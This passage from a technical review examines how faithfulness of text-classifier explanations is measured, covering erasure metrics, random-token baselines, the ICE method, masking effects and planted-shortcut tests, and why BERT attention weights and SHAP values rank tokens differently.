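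Such reversals also happen with real models. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) had GPT-2 classify German texts and compared each explanation with random token sets of the same size. When the test kept the top 10% of tokens, attention beat 47.2% of the random sets and gradient scores beat 54.5%. When it kept the top 20%, attention did better, beating 52.7% of the random sets while gradient scores beat 46.2%.

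### Erasure studies and ERASER

In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined comprehensiveness and sufficiency in the form most later studies use. They report that earlier researchers had erased words and measured the effect. One study counted how many important tokens had to be removed before the prediction flipped, and another correlated attribution scores with the effect of removing each token alone. In image classification, researchers had removed regions of pixels in order of importance.

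ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which human annotators marked the words or sentences that support each label. These marks serve to measure plausibility, and the removal metrics measure faithfulness separately. DeYoung and colleagues needed a way to choose *k* for methods that score every token, and set it to the average length of the human-marked passages in each dataset. They also averaged over several removal lengths:

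AOPC = [ 1 / (B + 1) ] × Σ_{b=0}^{B} [ f(x) − f(x∖r_b) ]

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", where the curve plots confidence against the amount of text removed. ERASER uses B = 5, with r_1 to r_5 holding the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. No tokens are removed at b = 0, so that term is always zero, and the score is only 5/6 even if the confidence falls from 1 to 0 at the first step. The AOPC version of sufficiency uses r_b in place of x∖r_b.

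With removal lengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3 tokens, the AOPC for "not bad film" is (0 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.30 for SHAP and (0 + 0.00 + 0.40 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.175 for attention. SHAP has the higher average, but the average weights all lengths equally, and a developer who will only look at the top two words has no particular reason to accept that weighting.

Another adjustment takes account of how much confidence a text has to lose. Suppose a hate-speech classifier gives "not hateful" a confidence of 0.90 even on an empty text. A harmless post at 0.95 then loses only 0.05 when the test removes everything, whereas a hateful post may lose far more. Normalised metrics divide by the difference between the full text and an empty or fully masked text, written ∅:

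normalised comprehensiveness = [ f(x) − f(x∖r_k) ] / [ f(x) − f(∅) ]

normalised sufficiency = [ f(r_k) − f(∅) ] / [ f(x) − f(∅) ]

Higher is better for both. Some versions clip the scores to the range 0 to 1. Without clipping, SHAP's normalised comprehensiveness at k = 1 is 0.60 / 0.30 = 2.00, because masking "not" lowers the confidence more than masking the whole text does. The division also magnifies small changes when the classifier is nearly as confident on an empty text as on the full text. If f(x) is 0.52 and f(∅) is 0.50, a fall of 0.10 becomes a score of 5. Basu and Chakraborty use normalised sufficiency, which they call "normalized score retention", but mainly report how often an explanation beats random tokens, because that figure stays stable when the divisor is small.

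### Random tokens as a yardstick

Removing any words damages a text, and a comprehensiveness of 0.10 may be impressive for one classifier but worthless for another. The test therefore needs a random baseline, which is the score that randomly chosen tokens get under the same conditions. An explanation's score divided by this baseline is its ratio to random, and a ratio of 1.0 means the explanation is no better than chance.

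For "not bad film" at k = 1, the three possible removals change the confidence by 0.60, 0.40 and 0.00, an average of 0.33. SHAP's ratio is 1.8 and attention's is 0. At k = 2, the three possible pairs give 0.30, 0.60 and 0.40, an average of 0.43. The ratios are 0.69 for SHAP and 0.92 for attention, so attention did better than SHAP at k = 2, but both did worse than chance.

DeYoung and colleagues reported random baseline scores, averaged over ten runs, alongside the scores for their explanation methods. The table shows AOPC comprehensiveness for five datasets, with ratios calculated from their figures. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text, but they weight those copies differently.

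| Dataset and task | Attention | LIME | Random | Attention's ratio | LIME's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews, sentiment | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| FEVER, checking claims | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| MultiRC, reading comprehension | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| CoS-E, common-sense questions | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| e-SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 1.3 | 5.4 |

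Attention performed close to the random-token baseline on both e-SNLI and CoS-E, although its raw scores were better on e-SNLI. Its sufficiency on e-SNLI was worse than chance, at 0.583 against 0.487 for random tokens. These attention weights come from an extra layer on top of BERT and a recurrent network, so they are weak evidence about the attention heads inside BERT.

A ratio is useless when the baseline is close to zero. On Evidence Inference, another ERASER dataset, attention scored −0.002 and random tokens −0.001. The ratio is 2.0, even though removing attention's top tokens made the model slightly more confident. In such cases, it is better to use the difference between the two scores or count how often the explanation beats random tokens.

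### Removal length, sign and redundancy

Removing a fixed number of tokens, *k*, takes a larger share of a short text than of a long one. Five tokens are 24% of a 21-token tweet but only 2% of a 231-token review, so a smaller change in the model's output on the reviews is weak evidence about the explanation. Removing a percentage instead, as ERASER does, is fairer, though it doesn't make the texts equivalent. Twenty per cent is four tokens of the tweet and 46 of the review, and 1% of the tweet is less than one token. It also helps to compare against removing random sets of the same size, because text length affects those results too.

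Absolute change ignores the direction of a token's effect. Suppose a classifier labels "superb acting but the plot drags" positive with a confidence of 0.70, and masking "drags" raises this to 0.95. The absolute change is 0.25, the same as if "drags" had supported the prediction, while the comprehensiveness is −0.25. Absolute change is defensible if the tester only wants to know which tokens had an effect. Attention scores are never negative, so they cannot show much more than that. For SHAP, testers should use absolute change if they rank tokens by the absolute size of their SHAP values, and comprehensiveness if they rank them from most positive to most negative. If they rank by absolute size and then measure comprehensiveness, SHAP gets a lower score for correctly identifying the strongest evidence against the prediction.

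Absolute changes also don't cancel out when averaged. If removing irrelevant tokens raises the confidence by 0.05 in one text and lowers it by 0.05 in another, the mean signed change is zero but the mean absolute change is 0.05. A positive mean absolute change is therefore not evidence of faithfulness without a random baseline for comparison.

Every version of this test works poorly when evidence is redundant. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." Removing any one adjective may change nothing, because the other two still support the prediction. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, make the same point about a model that needs only one of two features to be present. Whichever feature the test removes first appears useless.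 Averaging over longer removals helps, because confidence falls once all the adjectives are gone, but a ranking still gets no credit for the first ones removed.

### Masked texts are unlike training texts

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, examine how leaving masked texts out of fine-tuning affects the test. For one fixed model, the changed tokens must have caused any fall in confidence, since the tester changed nothing else. Hase and colleagues therefore think it is too weak to argue, as critics usually do, that confidence may fall because the text has become strange and not because information is missing.

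They object instead to what determines the model's response to the strange text. For example, if a BERT model is fine-tuned to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, masking the only word always produces the same input, a lone [MASK], which never occurs in the fine-tuning data. The model's confidence on that input depends largely on the random seed and on the developer's choices of model and settings, yet every attribution and removal score includes that confidence. Readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and Hase and colleagues call an explanation that reflects something else "socially misaligned".

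Some ways of removing tokens are less disruptive than others. Hase and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies each of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on SNLI (the sentence-pair task behind e-SNLI) and on the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They then measured how far accuracy fell when they removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens using each of five methods. They replaced tokens with [MASK], set their embeddings to zero, cut them out of the text, averaged predictions over substitutes proposed by a language model, or edited the attention mask so that no position could attend to them. Each method removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy came from the method.

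The [MASK] token and the attention mask did best. On the Treebank, zero embeddings lowered BERT's score by up to 10.45 points more than [MASK] did, and cutting tokens out lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than the attention mask did. The language-model substitutes were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although they look like the most natural choice.

Bastings and colleagues got a different answer with a different test. They ran LIME with several ways of removing tokens and checked whether it found tokens that BERT was known to depend on. Replacing tokens with the tokenizer's "unknown word" token worked better than using [MASK] in almost all configurations, and erasing them was worse on average than either. They suggest that [MASK] does worse because it never appears during fine-tuning, whereas the unknown-word token does. Both studies found that plain deletion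 is a poor choice for encoders, but together they don't settle which token to use instead.

Hase and colleagues also propose training the model to handle missing tokens. During fine-tuning, they add to each batch a second copy of every text, with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. The resulting models lost only 0.7 points of accuracy on average across six datasets. On texts with missing tokens, they were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary models, and the choice of replacement made little difference.

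Retraining also changed the removal scores. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points out of 100. Hase and colleagues reason that it is easier to find tokens whose removal sends the confidence to 0 or 1 when the model has never seen texts with tokens removed. Retraining can even change how methods rank. Anchors is a method that searches for a few words that keep the prediction stable. On SNLI, it had better sufficiency than LIME on ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0, lower being better) but worse on the retrained ones (31.0 against 27.1).

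However, retraining produces a different classifier. Basu and Chakraborty make this objection to a related method that fine-tunes a model on altered texts before testing it. Someone auditing a deployed classifier needs to know whether explanations of that classifier are faithful. Training on masked copies suits developers who can still choose how to build their model.

### When SHAP and the test use the same mask

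The removal test evaluates masking-based SHAP on the same kind of masked texts that produced its scores. One term in a token's SHAP value is the change in output from adding the token to all the others, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), weighted by 1/n. If the test uses the same mask and output scale, it measures this same change when it removes the token at k = 1. For "not", this term contributes 0.60 / 3 = 0.20 of the SHAP value of 0.25. The weight is only 1/231 in a 231-token review, but the other terms also measure responses to masked texts. If the classifier responds oddly to [MASK], that response will affect both SHAP's scores and the test results. Attention scores come from the intact text, so they don't have this advantage in the test.

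Zhou and Shah examine the extreme case of overlap between explanations and metrics. They call a metric solvable if one can search directly for the explanation that scores best on it. Two metrics don't require a search, because occlusion provably achieves the best possible result on both. Occlusion scores each word by how much the output changes when that word alone is removed. The two metrics are the rate at which removing the top word flips the prediction, and the rank correlation between the scores and the effects of single-word removals. A method can therefore rank first on a metric merely because the metric repeats the method's definition.

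Zhou and Shah used a beam search to find word rankings that score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The search builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. They explained a RoBERTa classifier on Treebank sentences, which averaged 19 words. The test deleted words outright, and each score is an average over all possible numbers of deleted words.

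| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |

SHAP's comprehensiveness is 2.8 times the random baseline. It is unclear how much of this comes from SHAP and the comprehensiveness metric both removing words, since Zhou and Shah did not vary what replaced the removed words or test attention. Most of the methods that remove words have scores among the best. But integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an empty baseline to the actual text and removes no words, scored slightly better on comprehensiveness than occlusion, which does remove them.

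Optimising for the metric does not necessarily produce a bad explanation. To test the objection that beam search would exploit quirks of the model, Zhou and Shah added random noise to the rankings. The high scores should have collapsed if they depended on a few unusual combinations of words, but they declined only slightly faster than those of other methods. Hase and colleagues found something similar with a cruder search, which tried random sets of tokens and kept the best one. With the same limit on model runs, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

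Whether SHAP's advantage in this test is unfair depends on the test's purpose. The advantage is fair if a developer wants to know which words would change the prediction if they were removed, because SHAP measures nearly the same thing. If the test is meant to support a claim about how the model processed the intact text, the comparison with attention is partly circular, because SHAP also replaces tokens to compute its scores. A tester can reduce the circularity by using different replacements for the scores and the test, such as [MASK] for the scores and words from other texts for the test.

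### ICE: the same explanation under two replacements

Basu and Chakraborty's Intervention-Consistent Explanation (ICE) method compares an explanation with random token sets under two ways of altering the text. For each text, ICE keeps the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest, which makes it a sufficiency test. It either deletes the other tokens (deletion) or replaces them with tokens sampled from other texts in the dataset (infill), using a blacklist to exclude words that give away a label. ICE repeats this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets it beats, averaged over 500 texts per dataset. They call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60% and "anti-faithful" if it is below 50%.

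Their example is "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", in which "gorgeous" and "seductive" are the top-ranked words. The full text scores 0.78 and the empty text 0.50, a difference of 0.28. Deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72, which retains 0.22 / 0.28 = 79% of that signal, and the win rate is 92%. Infilling them instead gives "gorgeous a seductive an", which retains 39%, and the win rate drops to 68%.

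The main experiments covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The four tasks were classifying sentiment in short sentences, sentiment in IMDB reviews, sentence pairs from e-SNLI, and news topics from AG News. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention (averaged over all layers and heads) and gradient scores, but not SHAP.

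In 5 of the 28 attention comparisons, switching between deletion and infill moved the win rate across 55%, their threshold for positive evidence. These are the attention win rates for some of the models:

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-2, short sentences | 60.6% | 52.4% |
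| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The largest gap between the win rates under deletion and infill is 44 percentage points, for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. Deletion usually gave the higher win rate on short texts. On IMDB, infill gave the higher rate for four of the seven models, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves a badly damaged text. Changing the dataset can therefore change a faithfulness score by affecting the test, even if the explanations are just as good. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both deletion and infill and treating the gap as uncertainty.

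Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method fell below 50%. Fourteen of these were gradient scores, half of the gradient results, and four were attention. In the worst examples, the gradient method picked the word "a" from a sentence full of praise. The 18 may not all be worse than random, because six lie within three points of 50%, and the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty report for other results extend 1.8 to 5.5 points either way.

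The models also differ greatly from fine-tuned BERT. They classify by completing a prompt, and the wording of the prompt affects the results. Attention's win rate on GPT-2 was 72.7% with one prompt for short sentences and 43.4% with another. GPT-2 got only 52% of the labels right with the first prompt, about chance for two classes, so there was little reasoning for an explanation to be faithful to.

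An appendix tests BERT-base, which is closer to the classifiers in this report. It covers LIME, integrated gradients, attention and gradients on five datasets, with 100 random token sets per text. The table shows the average share of the prediction signal that the top-ranked tokens retained, and the share of texts in which they had a statistically significant advantage over random tokens.

| Method | Short sentences: signal retained | Significant texts | IMDB: signal retained | Significant texts |
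|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.617 | 11.4% | 0.182 | 0% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.492 | 0% | 0.149 | 0% |
| Attention | 0.398 | 0% | 0.385 | 33.2% |
| Gradient | 0.394 | 0% | 0.519 | 57.4% |

LIME was the best method on short sentences, but on long reviews it was nearly the worst and ranked below attention. No method had a significant result on any text in the other three datasets.

The 0% rates rule out widespread strong faithfulness on those datasets, but not a modest advantage over chance. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, even for an explanation that beats every set. Basu and Chakraborty also correct for testing many texts at once, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a level of 10%. If the correction covers all 500 texts of a dataset, no rate between 0% and 10% can occur, so a result of 0% is compatible with explanations that beat all 100 random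 sets on as many as 49 texts.

### Planted shortcuts

In a removal test, researchers infer which tokens the model used from how it reacts to texts with tokens removed. They can avoid this inference by building a dataset in which they know which tokens the model must use. Bastings and colleagues enlarge a real dataset by 20% with synthetic examples. Each is a real text with marker tokens inserted, and the markers alone decide its label. In the simplest design, the token "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1. In a harder one, a marker counts only if another special token is also present, and in a third, the order of two markers decides the label.

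The next step is to check that the model depends on the markers. On a test set where every text contains the shortcut, a model trained on the mixed data must reach nearly 100% accuracy, and a model trained on the original data must do no better than chance. BERT trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, while the models trained on the original data scored 50%. An explanation is faithful if it ranks the markers at the top. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that are markers.

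For BERT, the best method scored each token by the length of the gradient vector at its embedding, with precision between 0.87 and 1.00. Averaging the vector's entries instead, which lets positive and negative entries cancel, gave only 0.34 to 0.46. LIME ranged from 0.59 to 1.00 in its best configuration. The other methods tested were integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input.

The result for gradients conflicts with the removal test of Zhou and Shah, in which the length of the gradient vector had the worst comprehensiveness apart from random tokens. Zhou and Shah also ran planted tests on sentiment data with randomised labels, where gradients were less dependable. They planted ordinary text, either one word such as "excellent" or "terrible", a sentence such as "I like this movie.", or systematic changes to function words and punctuation. When they added a single word to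 texts of one class only, the gradient method's precision was 0.51, while SHAP, LIME and occlusion all reached 1.00. A marker that occurs nowhere else in the language may be easier to find with gradients than a familiar word.

SHAP did well on single words but less well on longer shortcuts. For planted sentences, its precision was 0.61 when both classes received them and 0.75 when only one did. For changed function words, it was 0.65 and 0.62. Random scores had a precision of about 0.25 in all these cases. When sentences were planted in one class, the lowest-ranked planted word was on average 98% of the way down SHAP's list, compared with 88% for random scores. SHAP ranked most of the sentence near the top but put at least one of its words almost at the bottom.

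Zhou, Booth and colleagues tested attention by assigning random labels to beer reviews, then changing every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The classifier, a recurrent network with one attention layer, reached more than 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, or 10.3% on average over eleven training runs. This is a poor result, but as in BERT, earlier layers had already mixed information between words, so the attention may have gone to positions that had absorbed information from the articles. The same study tested SHAP only on images, and none of the three planted-shortcut studies compared SHAP with BERT's own attention.

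## Why attention and SHAP rank tokens differently

SHAP removes tokens from the input and measures how the output changes, so its values reflect everything the model does in between. An attention weight is just one quantity the model computes along the way. The two rankings agree only if the tokens with the largest attention weights also change the output most when removed, and several features of BERT make this less likely. SHAP also contributes to the disagreement because its values depend on the mask and on how many masked texts the user runs through the model.

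### Large weights on small vectors

Because an attention weight only scales a value vector, a large weight on a very short vector contributes almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position *i* as

y_i = Σ_j a_ij f(x_j)

where f(x_j) is the vector of token *j* after the head has applied its value and output matrices. They measure a token's contribution by the length of a_ij f(x_j) instead of by a_ij alone. Suppose the vectors for "film", "bad" and "not" have lengths of 0.2, 2.0 and 4.0. With the attention scores of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 from the invented example, the contributions are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.80, which reverses attention's ranking.

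Kobayashi and colleagues ran pretrained BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages and measured the lengths of the vectors that attention weights multiply. The standard deviation of these lengths averaged 22% of the mean, and in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Common words had much shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and its vector length. The correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06, or 0.28 when special tokens, full stops and commas were excluded. BERT therefore reduces the influence of words like "the" mainly by shortening their vectors, which attention weights do not measure.

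Length is an imperfect measure too, because a long vector may point in a direction that the classification layer ignores. A stripped-down classifier with one attention layer shows what else matters. Let c_j be the output the classifier would give if token *j* received all the attention, so that the actual output is f = Σ_j a_j c_j. If we remove token *i* and the other weights grow in proportion to fill the gap, the output falls by

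[ a_i / (1 − a_i) ] × (c_i − f)

The weight determines only the first factor. The second is the difference between what the token contributes and what the text as a whole already gives. Here is a text of three tokens with an output of 1.0:

| Token | Attention weight a | Output c if it had all the attention | Fall in output when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.3 | −1 | −0.86 |
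| C | 0.2 | 4 | 0.75 |

Token A gets half of the attention, but removing it doesn't change the output, because the other two tokens together give the same result. This happens even in the simplest attention model, which has no later layers.

In long texts, different sets of attention weights can give the same output. For example, if three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3, the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2.0, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token ranks first in one case and last in the other. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that this also happens in BERT. A value vector has 64 entries, so a change to the weights must satisfy 64 equations to keep a head's output the same, and one more to keep the weights adding up to 1. Any text of more than 65 tokens has more weights than equations, so infinitely many sets of weights give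 the same output. In a 231-token review, the weights can change in at least 166 independent ways without affecting the output.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that this proof treats the weights as free numbers, although the model has to compute them from queries and keys. It points out that the size of the key vectors then strongly affects whether the output determines the weights. The model may therefore be unable to produce some of the alternative weights. The objection doesn't undermine Brunner and colleagues' practical suggestion, which is to subtract the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. They call the remainder effective attention. On Wikipedia passages, raw and effective attention were identical up to 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as the passages grew longer.

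### No sign and no class

Unlike SHAP values, attention scores have no sign and are the same for every class. If the user sorts SHAP values from most positive to most negative, a word that strongly lowers the predicted class's score comes last, while attention may rank it first. Sorting by absolute size removes any disagreement caused by the missing sign.

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how often attention misleads in this way. The test removes the token with the largest absolute score and checks whether the model's confidence moves in the direction the score's sign implies. Attention fails when removing its top token makes the model more confident. The table shows failure rates for attention and for three ways of combining it with its gradient. Yelp has five sentiment classes here, AG News has four news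 topics, and VQA 2.0 consists of questions about images.

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient (scaled attention) | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight × sign of the gradient only | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of the gradient only | 15% | 7% | 25% |

Liu and colleagues take these results as evidence that an explanation must be able to show direction. But direction seems to be only part of the problem, because in their tests, multiplying attention by the size of the gradient, which carries no sign, reduced the failures at least as much as multiplying by the sign did. One likely reason is that attention often picks a token that hardly matters, and removing such a token is about as likely to raise the model's confidence as to lower it. Multiplying by the gradient's size favours tokens that matter more, and most of those support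 the prediction.

The text classifiers in this study were recurrent and convolutional networks, not transformers. Liu and colleagues tested transformers only on questions about images, where the tokens include image regions. On these questions, attention failed 45.4% of the time, against 46.8% for random scores. Its comprehensiveness was well above chance (0.136 against 0.028), so attention did find influential tokens but gave almost no indication of the direction of their influence. Multiplying the weights by vector length, as Kobayashi and colleagues recommend, helped only a little (42.3% and 0.146). Scaled attention from the last layer failed less often (28.7%), but its comprehensiveness of 0.127 was no better than plain attention's. A version that combines weights and gradients from all layers did much better on both measures (21.2% and 0.318), so the last layer alone evidently misses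 much of what these models do.

### Last-layer positions hold mixtures

Brunner and colleagues measured how much BERT's layers mix information between positions. For each position and layer, they calculated how sensitive the vector there is to small changes in each input token, then converted these sensitivities into shares that add up to 100%. They used pretrained BERT-base and 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, averaging 58 tokens each.

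The median contribution of a position's own token to the representation there was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, a different token contributed the most at 30% of positions. At these positions, a user who assigns the attention weight to the word printed there credits a word that is not the largest contributor.

The mixing has limits. With 58 tokens, an equal split would give each one 1.7%, so a share of 10.7% is about six times that. Brunner and colleagues also identified 93% of the original tokens from their last-layer vectors by applying a linear transformation and searching for the nearest token in the same text. Most of the outside information came from neighbouring words, so when an attention score belongs partly to another word, that word will often be only one or two positions away. But in a phrase like "not bad",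 a shift of one word is enough to reverse the ranking.

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) provides a rough test of whether mixing harms attention explanations. The study placed the same kind of attention layer on top of five encoders, including BERT and a simple network that processes each word separately, without mixing. It then removed tokens in order of importance until the prediction changed. With plain attention, this required removing 59% of the tokens for BERT and 41% for the simple network. With scaled attention, it required removing 52% for BERT and 17% for the simple network.

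When the order came from the effect of removing each word alone, the corresponding averages were about 44% and 36%. This much smaller gap suggests that the difference under attention is not only because BERT's predictions are harder to change. The figures fit well with the explanation proposed by Chrysostomou and Aletras, that attention is more informative about a model when the vectors below it contain less context, although the encoders differ in many other ways.

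Residual connections let information bypass the last layer's attention. That layer adds its attention output to the existing [CLS] vector, which already contains information gathered from the text over eleven earlier layers. If "terrible" has already pushed this vector towards "negative", the last layer can give the word little attention without changing the prediction. The word's attention score is then low, but its SHAP value is large because masking it at the input removes its influence along every path.

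### Separators and punctuation

BERT gives much of its attention to tokens that carry little information. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, recorded the attention of pretrained BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separator token, [SEP]. This token appears twice in a passage, so it would have received about 1/64 of the attention if all tokens had received equal shares.

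Clark and colleagues think that heads attend to [SEP] when their usual function doesn't apply. In one head, for example, the direct object of a verb attends to that verb, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Gradients support this view, since a small change in the attention to [SEP] hardly affected the model's output from the fifth layer on. Kobayashi and colleagues' results are also consistent with it. They found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the weight on [SEP] and the length of the vector it multiplies, so larger weights tended to multiply shorter vectors.

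The usual attention score leaves out [SEP] and [CLS], but idle heads can still distort it. Suppose an idle head puts 96% of its weight on special tokens and scatters the other 4% over the words. If the user averages the heads before rescaling, this head barely affects the scores. If the user rescales each head first, the scattered 4% becomes 100%, and the idle head counts as much as any other. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) also warns against drawing conclusions from the attention between words alone if special tokens turn out to matter for predictions.

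Full stops and commas remain in the attention ranking. They receive a lot of attention in BERT's deepest layers, which the usual score relies on. According to Brunner and colleagues, the sharp peak for punctuation in layers 10 to 12 lies in the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. The top-ranked token may therefore be a comma that the classifier doesn't need.

Another weakness of the last layer's [CLS] row is that its attention is very spread out. Clark and colleagues measured an entropy of 3.89 nats, the same as if attention were divided equally among about 49 tokens. When dozens of words have similar weights, tiny differences decide their order, and a rank correlation counts those differences as much as large ones. Clark and colleagues link the broad attention to a pretraining task in which BERT used [CLS] to predict whether two passages belonged together. Fine-tuning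 trains [CLS] for a different task, so its attention may be more focused in the fine-tuned classifier.

### Which scores can be Shapley values

Attention weights also lack efficiency and the null-player property, two of the properties that define SHAP values. The weights always add up to 1, whereas the SHAP values for "not bad film" add up to 0.30. Rescaling the weights would fix the total, but "film" would still receive half the credit for an output it never changes. Softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so even tokens that have no effect on the output receive some credit.

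Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, give the proof mentioned earlier that attention weights cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. They prove the same for leave-one-out (occlusion) scores. For "not bad film", the leave-one-out scores add up to 1.00 instead of 0.30, but they rank the three tokens in the same order as SHAP. A method can therefore produce the same ranking as SHAP even if its scores are not Shapley values.

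Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend attention flow because it yields Shapley values, at least layer by layer, but these values divide up flow rather than the classifier's confidence. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) proves a similar result for its own version of the method and calls the correspondence trivial. In that proof, the payoff of a set of tokens is the sum of their individual flows, so each token's Shapley value is its own flow. The same step would turn any list of numbers into Shapley values. The paper adds that the original version of attention flow may violate symmetry, because it can divide the flow unequally between tokens that contribute equally.

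### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers first argued about attention explanations using recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and often had a single attention layer on top. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights that left such a model's decision unchanged. According to Brunner and colleagues' summary, Jain and Wallace found such weights, as well as only weak to moderate correlations between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance. They reasoned that if very different weights lead to the same decision, the original weights can hardly explain it.

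In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero one after another. The model's decision changed after fewer removals when they ordered the weights by gradient than when they ordered them by size. This is more direct evidence about rankings because it tests the weights the model actually used. It also agrees with the later success of scaled attention.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that alternative attention weights are easy to find but perform worse on a simple diagnostic task. The learned weights must therefore contain something useful that the alternatives lack, and attention may be a reasonable explanation in some models. The two sides were partly answering different questions. The existence of alternatives shows that a model's decision doesn't determine its weights, but not that the learned weights are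 arbitrary or misrepresent how the model combined the words in a given input.

Neither position applies directly to BERT. In the recurrent models, everything the output layer received had passed through a single attention layer. A BERT classifier has 144 attention tables, with residual connections around each layer, so a single row of weights from the last layer accounts for a smaller part of the computation. If anything, this strengthens the case against the usual attention score and gives more reason to consider methods that use all the layers.

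Some later researchers tried to improve attention instead of judging it. Chrysostomou and Aletras changed the classifier so that it learns one extra number for every word in the vocabulary. From this number and the word's embedding, it computes a score *s* that depends on the word alone and not on its context. The vector for the whole text is then

c = Σ_i h_i a_i s_i

where h_i is the encoder's vector for token *i* and a_i is its attention weight. The extra score is meant to restore the link to individual words that mixing weakens. On BERT, the share of tokens that had to go before the prediction changed fell from 59% to 46% for plain attention and from 52% to 29% for scaled attention. The F1 score fell by at most 0.02 on any dataset.

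Part of this gain may have nothing to do with attention. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that, in most cases, their change also reduced the number of tokens that other explanation methods needed to flip a prediction, as one would expect if the new classifiers were simply easier to flip. They also worked with an attention layer placed on top of BERT and left the attention inside BERT for future research. As with training on masked texts, a developer can use the technique when building a classifier, but not to explain an existing one.

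### SHAP's share of the disagreement

Not every difference between the rankings is an error of attention. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that attribution methods often disagree because they measure effects against different baselines, and so measure different quantities. In one of their simulations, a variable with an average of 2 adds its own value to the output. Its average contribution is 2 against a baseline of zero and 0 against its own mean, and both values are correct.

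Koenen and Wright used tables of numbers, where zero and the mean are obvious baselines. Text has no obvious baseline, and the official SHAP example shows how differently a classifier can respond to [MASK] and "...". SHAP rankings computed with different replacements may therefore differ from each other as well as from the attention ranking.

Sampling adds random error. For "not bad film", an estimate from ten random orders wrongly ranks "bad" above "not" if "bad" comes before "not" in three or fewer of them, which has a 17% chance of happening. The Permutation and Partition explainers avoid this error in the example, but neither is exact for longer texts with more complex interactions. A long review also has many words with SHAP values close to zero, so their order can be mostly noise.

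The last difficulty is that one number per token cannot represent how "not" reverses "bad", as the KernelSHAP example showed. More model runs cannot fix this. The scores also do not show that the two words interact, because a classifier that started at 0.50 and simply added 0.25 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad" would have the same SHAP values.

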